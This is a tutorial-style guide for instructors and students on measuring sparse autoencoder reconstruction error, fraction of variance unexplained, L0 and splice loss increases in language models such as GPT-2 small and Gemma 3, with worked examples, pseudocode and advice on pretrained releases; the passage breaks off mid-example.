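# Measuring sparse autoencoder reconstruction error and unexplained variance in student projects

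## What the exercise measures and what a student must know first

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a language model as a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They are appealing because people can often tell what a feature means. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one feature that is active on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences. But this representation always loses some information about the internal state, and the student exercise measures how much.

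The exercise measures how much of a model's state at some point in a text is missing from the SAE's list of active features. A student can measure how far the SAE's copy of the state is from the original, and can also put the copy back into the model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The two measurements may disagree, and much of the exercise is finding out why.

The prerequisites are modest: dot products and matrix multiplication, natural logarithms, and enough Python to run a model and change a vector halfway through.

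### Activations, the residual stream and cross-entropy

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part takes its input from the token's running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

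An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In this exercise it is usually the residual stream after a chosen layer, which has 512 numbers in the small model Pythia-70M. Replacing the residual stream at every token replaces all the input to the later layers, while replacing only an MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact for those layers to use.

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability of the token that really came next:

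$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the true token at position $t$. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. A model that gives the true token a probability of one quarter has a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, on that token, and a model that gives it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is $e^{\mathrm{CE}}$, so students will need to convert.

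### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers into a list $\mathbf{f}$ of $M$ feature values, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns the list back into a vector of the original length. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write them as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

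Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives one feature a score for this activation, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a fixed bias. In this exercise, "feature" means one hidden unit together with its direction, whether or not anyone can say what it stands for. Some SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding, so a student who rewrites the encoder by hand should check whether the weights were trained this way.

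Three activation functions are common:

- ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the others to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores, with $k$ fixed in advance.
- JumpReLU keeps a score, unchanged, if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE has learned for that feature.

For scores of 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.2, ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3.0 and 0.9, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps only 3.0.

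Training adjusts the weights to make a two-part loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first part of the training loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features. ReLU SAEs usually penalize the sum of the feature values (the L1 penalty), because a count of active features has no useful gradient for training. JumpReLU SAEs penalize the count itself and estimate the missing gradient. TopK SAEs need no penalty, since $\sigma$ already fixes the count.

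The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily training weighs sparsity against reconstruction error. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that too high a value discards information, while too low a value leaves so many features active that people can no longer interpret them. When Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied the coefficient in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, unexplained variance and the number of active features traded off along a smooth curve, with no kink to mark a best value. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts. The error a student measures therefore depends partly on the value of $\lambda$ chosen by whoever trained the SAE.

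### Why some error is there by design

The L1 penalty produces error even where a perfect reconstruction is available. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the smallest possible example, an SAE with a single feature that has to reconstruct the number 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and feature value $f$, the loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + f$$

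The exact answer, $f = 1$, gives a loss of 1. The loss is lowest at $f = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it is 0.75, so training converges to half the true value. This bias is called shrinkage, and it makes the reconstructions of L1-trained SAEs systematically too short.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty and are trained only to reconstruct accurately, but their reconstructions are still imperfect because a few dozen active features cannot in general reproduce a vector of several hundred or several thousand independent numbers. A bigger dictionary reduces the error only up to a point. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to the error of SAEs of increasing size and got a substantially better fit when they included a remainder that no increase in size removes. They had not expected this remainder, and suggested that activations may contain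 other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case plain noise, that a sparse sum of directions captures badly.

Some reconstruction error is expected, and a student who finds an error of exactly zero has probably made a mistake. The error may still matter, because the SAE could be dropping either noise or something that later layers use. The size of the error alone isn't enough to tell which.

### One activation from start to finish

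An example with made-up numbers shows the whole procedure. The activation is $\mathbf{x} = (3.8,\ 3.4)$. The SAE has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, and its biases are zero. Its encoder scores each feature by the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with that feature's direction, and TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the highest-scoring feature.

1. Encode. The scores are 3.8, 3.4 and 5.0. TopK keeps the 5.0 and zeroes the others.
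2. Decode. Five times $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ gives the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (3,\ 4)$.
3. Subtract. The SAE error is $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = (0.8,\ -0.6)$, with a squared length of 1. The squared length of the activation is 26.
4. Splice. The student puts $(3,\ 4)$ where $(3.8,\ 3.4)$ was and lets the model run on through its remaining layers.
5. Compare. Say the untouched model gave the true next token a probability of 0.25 and the spliced model gives it 0.20. The loss goes from 1.39 to 1.61 nats, an increase of 0.22.

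In a real run, the student does this for every token in a large sample and averages the results. The subtraction also lets the student check the code. Activation equals reconstruction plus error, so adding the error back must restore the model's original outputs, up to rounding. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on tracing small sets of components through a model, uses this identity to run the model with SAEs in place while keeping its outputs the same. The error terms it adds back are not small. On that paper's prompts, the unexplained fraction of variance ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. In this exercise, splicing always means leaving the error out.

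### Why the exercise takes three measurements

Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation around their mean that the reconstructions reproduce. L0 is the average number of features active per token. The loss increase is the model's cross-entropy with the SAE spliced in minus its cross-entropy without the SAE.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of GPT-2, with 64 active features per token. The SAEs explain 99.6% of the variance, but one dominant direction in the activations inflates that percentage, a problem the exercise covers later.

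It is easy to get a good value for any one of these metrics alone. In the toy case, a student could switch on the first two features at 3.8 and 3.4 and get a perfect copy with no loss increase, but those values are just the activation's own two coordinates, so the features reveal nothing new. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction generally becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the number of coordinates in the activation. Sparsity alone is not enough either, because an SAE that never activates any feature has an L0 of zero but outputs the same bias vector for every token.

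Variance explained and L0 don't measure whether a reconstruction preserves the information that later layers use. Squared error weights a deviation only by its size, so it can be low even when the reconstruction loses a small component of the activation that the prediction depends on. Splicing the reconstruction into the model tests for this directly.

Even a perfect score on all three would not show that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide SAE that has a separate feature for every possible activation. A single active feature then reproduces each activation exactly, so splicing the reconstruction into the model does not increase the model's loss. They call the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Real dictionaries are finite, but the example is a good reason to report the dictionary size alongside the other numbers.

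### Where the splice test comes from

The first work on SAEs for language models used a different measure. In an interim report that preceded the main papers of 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge generated artificial data from known features and checked whether an SAE could recover them. This check doesn't work on a real language model, because its true features are unknown. An early forum post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, instead listed a low difference in perplexity "when replacing w/ reconstruction" among its goals for further work.

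Cunningham and colleagues reported such a test in September 2023. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is a loss increase of 0.47 nats (from 3.22 to 3.69). They listed this among the limitations of their method. In October, Bricken and colleagues tested a one-layer transformer. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's output increased the loss by 21% as much as setting them to zero would have, so they reported that 79% of the loss was recovered. A dictionary with 131,072 features instead of 4,096 recovered 94.5%. They asked readers to take these figures "with a significant grain of salt", mainly because they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further reduction in loss needing more features than the last. They wrote that the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of a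 model such an interpretation explains.

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues simplified the procedure by defining $\mathrm{CE}(\phi)$ as the model's average loss when a function $\phi$ is applied to the activations at the chosen point in the forward pass. The identity function gives the original model, a function that always returns zero gives the ablation baseline, and the SAE gives the spliced model. Gao and colleagues, also in 2024, used pretraining compute as a more informative unit. When they spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

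Papers still use the test regularly, but they differ in what they compare the spliced loss with. *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on making features more stable, scales it against the loss with activations set to zero. *SharedSAE* (2026), which builds one dictionary for several models, uses the loss with activations set to their mean. Delisle and Tan use the plain difference in cross-entropy, which is the loss increase in this exercise, and call it the splice cost.

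## Choosing course material, a model and a pretrained autoencoder

Instructors can get nearly everything they need for this exercise for free, including notebooks, language models and pretrained SAEs. Public courses and tutorials have students look up features, steer a model or read metrics off a training dashboard, but none of their published outlines lists the splice measurement as a task, so instructors will probably have to write that step themselves.

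### What the public exercises ask for

The largest set of exercises is in ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a free online curriculum with an in-person bootcamp in London. Older guides give outdated set numbers because ARENA has renumbered its exercises. In 2024 the SAE exercises were sets 1.3.1 and 1.3.2. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists three sets as of August 2026: 1.3.3 (Interpretability with SAEs), 1.4.2 (SAE Circuits) and 1.5.4 (Superposition & SAEs). ARENA has also moved its material to a new website and no longer updates the old pages, which are still online.

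In the superposition exercises, students train a tiny network that packs more features into its activations than it has dimensions, then train an SAE to recover them. They know the true features, so they can check the SAE against them. In the 2024 version of the main set, students loaded pretrained SAEs, rebuilt the parts of a feature dashboard and searched for features involved in a known behavior. A later part had them train SAEs and interpret the metrics that the software logged. That part comes closest to this exercise, but students don't learn how to compute variance explained by reading a logged value.

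ARENA's exercises rely on SAELens, a Python library for loading and training SAEs. Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation links to five notebooks: one on loading and analyzing pretrained SAEs, one on relating features to the output tokens they promote, one on training, and two that use synthetic data. *SAE tutorials* (이게될까, 2024) reproduces a 2024 version of the loading notebook in Korean. Its code runs GPT-2 with an SAE attached and the error term switched off, so the model continues from the reconstruction, as it does in a splice. The code keeps only the feature values and discards the model's predictions, but a student who kept the predictions could compute the spliced loss from them.

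Other material is for browsing or steering. The SAE problem in *Exercises*, an online problem set with solutions, has students run "The president of the United States" through GPT-2 small and find the five most active features at the last token. Students then look these up on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the texts on which each feature is active. In another problem from the set, students overwrite the residual stream at layer 6 with values from a different prompt. Combining the two problems gives students most of what a splice needs. They only have to write in the SAE's reconstruction instead of the other prompt's values.

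The notebook *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* (Wu, 2024) uses pyvene, a Stanford library for changing a model's activations as it runs. It lists the active features for a question about wormholes. The count at the first token is strange, which becomes important later. The notebook then adds 100 times one feature's direction to the residual stream while the model answers a question about dog breeds, and the answer drifts into time travel. This shows that the feature affects the output, but the notebook measures neither variance explained nor loss, so it does not show what the SAE leaves out. Google's newer tutorial seems to have a similar purpose, since Google's *Gemma Scope* page describes it as a way to visualize features and modify the model's behavior.

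### How university courses fit it in

Three American courses from spring 2026 had little or no lecture time dedicated to SAEs, and projects made up much of the coursework. None of their public pages lists a splice assignment.

Stanford names SAEs in the description of CS 221M, its course on mechanistic interpretability, but the schedule has no session devoted to them. The final project counts for 75% of the grade. According to Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, students work in groups of two or three, each with a mentor, and write a walk-through of one key figure from a published paper, but do not have to replicate the whole paper. This format would suit the splice exercise because the standard figure in SAE papers plots reconstruction quality against L0, and a small group can reproduce a few of its points.

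The University of Chicago's course on large language models has one session on superposition and SAEs, with readings that include papers by Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. The course also has three assignments and a quarter-long project, and students get cloud computing time from the company Modal. Neural Mechanics (Northeastern University, 2026) has no week on SAEs. Its teams spend the semester on a research paper about how models encode a concept from outside computer science, and Neuronpedia appears only as an optional tool in the second week of the project. A team that relies on an SAE could still use a splice measurement to check it.

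### Comparing the pretrained releases

Three public releases of pretrained autoencoders are good starting points. The oldest is for GPT-2 small, Gemma Scope is for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 is for the Gemma 3 models.

| | GPT-2 small residual SAEs | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-2 small (124M parameters) | Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
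| Where the SAEs apply | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs |
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
| Number of features | 24,576 | About 16,000 and up | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| L0 | Students measure it | In the folder name | Targets from 10 to 150, exact value in a settings file |
| Training text | OpenWebText, which is public | Google's pretraining text, not public | Google's pretraining text, not public |
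| Sequence length | 128 tokens in training | 1,024 tokens in evaluation | 1,024 tokens in evaluation |
| Published scores | Spliced loss by layer | Standard metrics for each SAE | Curves of FVU and loss increase |

GPT-2 small is the easiest to run. At 4 bytes per parameter, it takes about 0.5 GB of memory, compared with about 1.1 GB for Gemma 3 270M and more than 10 GB for Gemma 2 2B. The models' output scores also take memory. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so its scores for a single 1,024-token sequence take another 1.1 GB, while GPT-2's scores for a 128-token sequence take about 26 MB. Students who run out of memory on the 270M model should first reduce the number of sequences per batch. Wide SAEs can also be larger than the language model itself. One with 262,000 features for the 270M model has about 336 million weights.

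In Kaieda's experience, free Google Colab notebooks are enough to get started, and the interpretability chapter ran without trouble on a recent Mac. Students whose machines have little memory may need to rent a GPU for the sections of set 1.3.3 that use Gemma.

Another advantage of the GPT-2 SAEs is that students can draw test text from the public dataset the SAEs were trained on. Gemma's pretraining text is not public, so a student who measures a Gemma SAE on web text and gets a somewhat worse result than Google did may have made no mistake. The published GPT-2 results are also easier to compare with. The spliced loss stays below 3.6 nats at every layer, against about 3.3 for the untouched model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) plot their results as curves, so students have to read values off a graph. They used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million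 tokens in total, and left out special tokens such as the start-of-sequence marker.

The main weakness of the GPT-2 release is its age. It uses ReLU and the L1 penalty, so its reconstructions suffer from shrinkage, and Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* guide now labels this design "legacy". *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the release post, also includes a correction about a bug in the code for reviving inactive features, which someone pointed out soon after publication. After further tests, the authors judged that the SAEs were still quite good. These flaws do little harm in a first exercise, and shrinkage gives students a known source of error to look for.

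Gemma Scope 2 is better for comparisons because it has residual-stream SAEs for four layers of each model, at four widths and three L0 targets, or 48 combinations per model. The original Gemma Scope is reasonable for a class that wants to follow an existing Gemma 2 tutorial, but its smallest model is nearly ten times the size of Gemma 3 270M.

Licences need a quick check before instructors copy any material. McDougall and colleagues released the Gemma Scope 2 weights under CC-BY-4.0, which allows reuse with attribution, but Google licenses the Gemma models separately. The SAELens code has an MIT licence, which doesn't cover every SAE the library can load. ARENA's repository has no licence file, as Kaieda points out, so linking to its exercises is safer than republishing them.

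### Picking one SAE and loading it correctly

The Gemma Scope 2 files include many options, but most are easy to rule out for this exercise.

The SAE should match the version of the model. Google released SAEs for both the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3, and fine-tuned the chat SAEs on conversations. Projects that use ordinary web text should use the pretrained model and its SAE. The residual stream is the best place to start, partly because the effect on loss is easier to see there. McDougall and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more than attention or MLP SAEs did, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites.

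Students should also avoid SAEs with end-to-end fine-tuning. McDougall and colleagues briefly trained a few of their SAEs further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. Such an SAE will tend to do better on the splice test because it was trained on what the test measures. The loss increase is a more independent check on an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262,000 features and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 to most users. That advice is for people looking for interpretable features. A student measuring error can begin with the 16,000-feature version, which is much faster to download and run. The L0 labels are only approximate, and Google gives two different ranges for the highest one, 90 to 150 in the announcement and 60 to 150 in the model card, *Gemma Scope 2*. The settings file stored with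 each SAE gives the exact L0, and a student's measured L0 should be close to it.

The model card's sample code also seems to contain a mistake. It loads layer 12 from the four-layer set for the 4B model, but McDougall and colleagues list layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for that model. Layer 12 belongs to the 270M set. Copying an identifier from SAELens's list of pretrained SAEs is better.

Three conventions differ between the GPT-2 and Gemma releases, and getting any of them wrong will spoil the measurements without causing an error message:

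- The GPT-2 SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding. The Gemma Scope 2 weights already include this adjustment, so a student who subtracts the bias again will get a bad reconstruction.
- The GPT-2 SAE labeled layer 8 reads the residual stream before block 8, while a Gemma SAE labeled layer 8 reads it after block 8. Both count from zero.
- The GPT-2 SAEs expect activations from TransformerLens, a library that shifts GPT-2's weights so that the coordinates of each residual vector average to zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but activations taken from the standard Hugging Face version of GPT-2 will not match.

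SAELens handles the first automatically, and its version of GPT-2 handles the third. Instructors should still have the whole class use the same version of the library, because version 6 changed how SAEs load and many tutorials predate it.

### When to train a new SAE

Decode Research estimates that training a decent SAE for a real language model takes only a matter of hours on a single A100, a data-center GPU. Its smaller sample run trains an SAE with 16,384 features on a one-layer model of children's stories, using 30,000 batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens.

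Even so, most classes don't need to train their own SAE. Gemma Scope 2 already covers the obvious comparisons between layers, widths and L0 targets, and it includes runs with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers. Training a new SAE also makes bad results harder to diagnose, because the cause could be poor training rather than a mistake in the code.

Training an SAE becomes worthwhile when the question depends on how the SAE was trained. For example, a group testing whether the L1 penalty causes a particular error would need two SAEs that differ only in that penalty. Training is also the only option for a model or layer with no public SAE. In either case, the group should start with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features across a batch instead of the number for each token. Decode Research describes it as state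 of the art and easy to train. JumpReLU with its original penalty needs more tuning and ideally 2 billion tokens or more. Decode Research also finds that SAEs often train poorly in the 16-bit format bfloat16, so students should keep the SAE's weights in 32-bit precision.

No course could train a full suite of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind (2024) produced the original Gemma Scope using about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

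### A setup for a two-hour class

For a single class, GPT-2 small with the layer 8 SAE is the best choice. The instructor should prepare a Colab notebook that already loads the model, the SAE and about 200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, each beginning with the start-of-text token used in the SAE's training. These roughly 25,000 tokens are enough for a first estimate and few enough to rerun after every mistake. The notebook should also contain a working function that overwrites the residual stream, so that students spend their time on the measurements.

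Students can compute variance explained and L0 in the first hour, and the loss increase in the second. They should finish by adding the SAE error back and confirming that the original loss returns. Given the published results, a loss increase well above 0.3 nats is a reason to look for a bug. Printing the shape of every array helps, because Kaieda got stuck on array shapes far more often than on the mathematics. Kaieda also found that SAELens had not been installed even though it was on ARENA's list of required packages, so the instructor should test the notebook in a fresh session on the day of the class.

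### A setup for a multi-week project

A longer project should use Gemma Scope 2. A group of two or three can write and debug its code on the pretrained 270M model, using the 16,000-feature residual SAE at layer 9. It can then move to the 1B model, for which McDougall and colleagues published their curves. Layer 13, halfway through that model, has SAEs with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. The group can measure all three at one width to plot its own version of the published curve. On public text the values will differ from Google's, but FVU and the loss increase should both fall as L0 rises.

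This first stage should take a week or two for students who already know PyTorch, the Python library behind all of these tools. Those who don't will need longer. Participants in ARENA's January 2026 bootcamp, a strong group, estimated that its one-week interpretability block would have taken them 3.2 weeks on their own. Students can spend their remaining time on a question of their own, such as why two layers with similar FVU have different loss increases, and train a new SAE only if the released ones can't answer it.

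## Measuring reconstruction error and sparsity

Once students have loaded the model and the SAE, they can measure reconstruction error and sparsity using only the activations, the feature values and the reconstructions, before they look at any of the model's predictions.

### Collecting the totals

The evaluation text should be held out, meaning the SAE did not see it in training. This is easy for a group that trains its own SAE. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log about SAEs for three small Pythia models, took its test sequences from later in the same text stream as its training data. Students using a released SAE often can't find out which documents it was trained on. Accidental overlap should do little harm, because an SAE trained on hundreds of millions of tokens has little capacity to memorize any one of them.

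Students should also exclude padding tokens from these measurements. They should usually exclude the start-of-text token too, because the activation at the first position often has a norm many times larger than the others and can dominate every total.

For each batch, the code runs the model, takes the activations at the chosen layer, encodes and decodes them, and adds the results to running totals. It divides only once, at the end:

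```
# N counts tokens; n is the length of one activation
# keep all totals in 64-bit precision
N = err = sq = sq_hat = dot = cos = ratio = active = 0
total = zeros(n)

for batch in held_out_text:
    x    = activations(model, batch)     # one row per token
    f    = sae.encode(x)
    xhat = sae.decode(f)

    N      += number of rows in x
    total  += sum of the rows of x
    err    += sum((x - xhat)**2)
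    sq     += sum(x**2)
    sq_hat += sum(xhat**2)
    dot    += sum(x * xhat)
    cos    += sum over rows of cosine(x, xhat)
    ratio  += sum over rows of length(xhat) / length(x)
    active += count(f != 0)

mu         = total / N
variance   = sq / N - sum(mu**2)
mse        = err / N
fvu        = mse / variance
cosine     = cos / N
norm_ratio = ratio / N
bias       = sq_hat / dot
L0         = active / N
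```

The line for `variance` computes the variance as the average squared length minus the squared length of the mean, which avoids a second pass over the data. But these two numbers may be large and nearly equal, so subtracting them can give a badly wrong answer if the totals are kept in 32-bit precision.

### What each metric measures

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared length of the SAE error:

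$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\|\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|_2^2$$

MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so it is a poor way to compare layers. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out that later layers tend to have activations with larger norms, which raises the MSE. Some code averages the squared errors over the coordinates instead of summing them, which makes the MSE for GPT-2 small 768 times smaller. A student who averages in the numerator of FVU and sums in the denominator will get an FVU close to zero, and the code will not raise an error.

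FVU removes the scale by dividing the error by the variance of the activations about their mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1-\mathrm{FVU}$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean activation. FVU can also exceed 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes, because the errors can be larger than the activations' spread. With a published SAE, a value above 1 usually means the student has loaded the wrong layer or missed a convention such as the decoder bias.

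The mean in the denominator of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) should come from the same held-out tokens as the reconstruction error. That mean gives the smallest possible denominator, so any other choice makes the FVU look a little better. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses the training-set mean instead, which makes little difference if the two sets of text are alike.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

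$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t}{\|\mathbf{x}_t\|_2\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|_2}$$

Average cosine similarity weights every token equally, whereas a few tokens far from the mean can determine the FVU, so the two metrics can move in opposite directions. In *Your SAE looks solved*, TopK SAEs with 8 active features explained 81% of the variance in Pythia-70M and 96% in Pythia-410M, but cosine similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The average squared error was nearly four times as large in the bigger model, but FVU improved because the variance was about 18 times as large, with most of it in very few directions. These SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens each, so they are weak examples, but the same arithmetic applies to better ones.

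The norm ratio is the average of $\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|_2 / \|\mathbf{x}_t\|_2$. It looks like a direct test for the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect reconstruction is normally shorter than the original even when it has no such bias. They therefore ask what single factor would best rescale all the reconstructions. If that factor is $1/\gamma$, then $\gamma$ is the relative reconstruction bias. Setting the derivative of the rescaled error to zero gives

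$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_t \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t \mathbf{x}_t\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t}$$

A value of 1 means no overall bias in length, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. In the earlier toy example, the reconstruction $(3,\ 4)$ is 2% shorter than the activation $(3.8,\ 3.4)$, but both sums equal 25, so $\gamma = 1$ and rescaling would not reduce the error. If the SAE had returned $(1.5,\ 2)$, $\gamma$ would be 0.5, but the cosine similarity would still be 0.98. Cosine similarity can't detect shrinkage, and FVU doesn't distinguish it from other kinds of error.

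A student who finds $\gamma = 0.9$ can divide the reconstructions by 0.9 and measure again. This will lower the MSE, but it may not undo all the harm of the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that L1 training can also leave an SAE with worse feature directions, which rescaling doesn't change. Students should also check how shrinkage is defined before comparing published figures. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sums of absolute values, while the norm ratio uses vector lengths.

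In symbols, L0 is

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left|\{\,i : f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\neq 0\,\}\right|$$

None of the error metrics depends directly on how many features the SAE used, so each should be reported with L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, gives a typical L0 range of 20 to 200, where earlier work had found the most interpretable features. For a TopK SAE, measuring L0 is mostly a way to check the code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) calls L0 "effectively constant" at 64 for SAEs with $k = 64$, because it can fall below $k$ only when a token has fewer than $k$ positive scores.

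L0 also doesn't measure how much of the dictionary is in use. One of the Pythia-70M SAEs in *Your SAE looks solved* had an L0 of 8, but only 15% of its features were active anywhere in about 51,000 tokens. Some of the other features may activate only rarely, so students who report the share of active features should also give the number of tokens.

### Reading the metrics for a real SAE

Neuronpedia publishes these metrics for many SAEs. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* covers a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, which reads the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

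| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.54 |
| Variance explained | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 |
| Average length of activations | 149 |
| Average length of reconstructions | 138 |
| Norm ratio | 0.92 |
| Relative reconstruction bias | 1.00 |
| L0 | 80.47 |

About 80 features, or 0.5% of the dictionary, are active on an average token. The reconstructions are 7 or 8% shorter than the inputs. The relative reconstruction bias is 1.00, so making them longer would not reduce the error, as it would if shrinkage were the cause. The norm ratio also equals the cosine similarity, as it must for a single reconstruction whose length minimizes the error.

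The MSE makes sense only as an average over the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, since it looks far too small to be the total squared error for activations of length 149. Multiplying it by 2,304 gives a squared error of about 3,550 per token, which is the figure to compare with the `mse` in the pseudocode. The corresponding error vector is about 60 units long.

From the same numbers, the squared error is about 16% of the squared length of an average activation, so a student who forgot to subtract the mean would report about 84% of variance explained, compared with the published 75%. Part of the gap may instead come from how the evaluation averaged over tokens, which has caused confusion before.

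### Three formulas called FVU

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, ran into this confusion while testing k-means clustering as a simple alternative to SAEs. K-means sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average, much like an SAE with a single active feature per token. His first results for Pythia-70M suggested that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that SAEs needed an L0 above 100 to match it.

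Heimersheim's comparison was wrong because he computed the clustering scores himself but took the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, which used a different formula. When he used one formula for both, clustering explained 72 to 87% of the variance, which was comparable to basic SAEs but worse than the better ones, which often exceed 90%. He concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs. It is still a useful reference point because it shows how much variance one cluster per token can explain.

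Three different calculations go by the name FVU:

- The ratio of averages, or pooled formula, is the one defined above. It adds up the squared errors over all tokens, adds up the squared distances from the mean, and divides once.
- The average of per-token ratios divides each token's squared error by that token's squared distance from the mean, then averages the results.
- The average of per-dimension ratios computes a separate FVU for each coordinate of the activation, then averages over the coordinates.

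In symbols, the last two are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\frac{\|\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{\sum_t (x_{t,j}-\hat{x}_{t,j})^2}{\sum_t (x_{t,j}-\mu_j)^2}$$

Four made-up activations show how they differ. The activations are $(10, 0)$, $(-10, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and their squared reconstruction errors are 4, 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean activation is zero, so the squared distances from the mean are 100, 100, 1 and 1.

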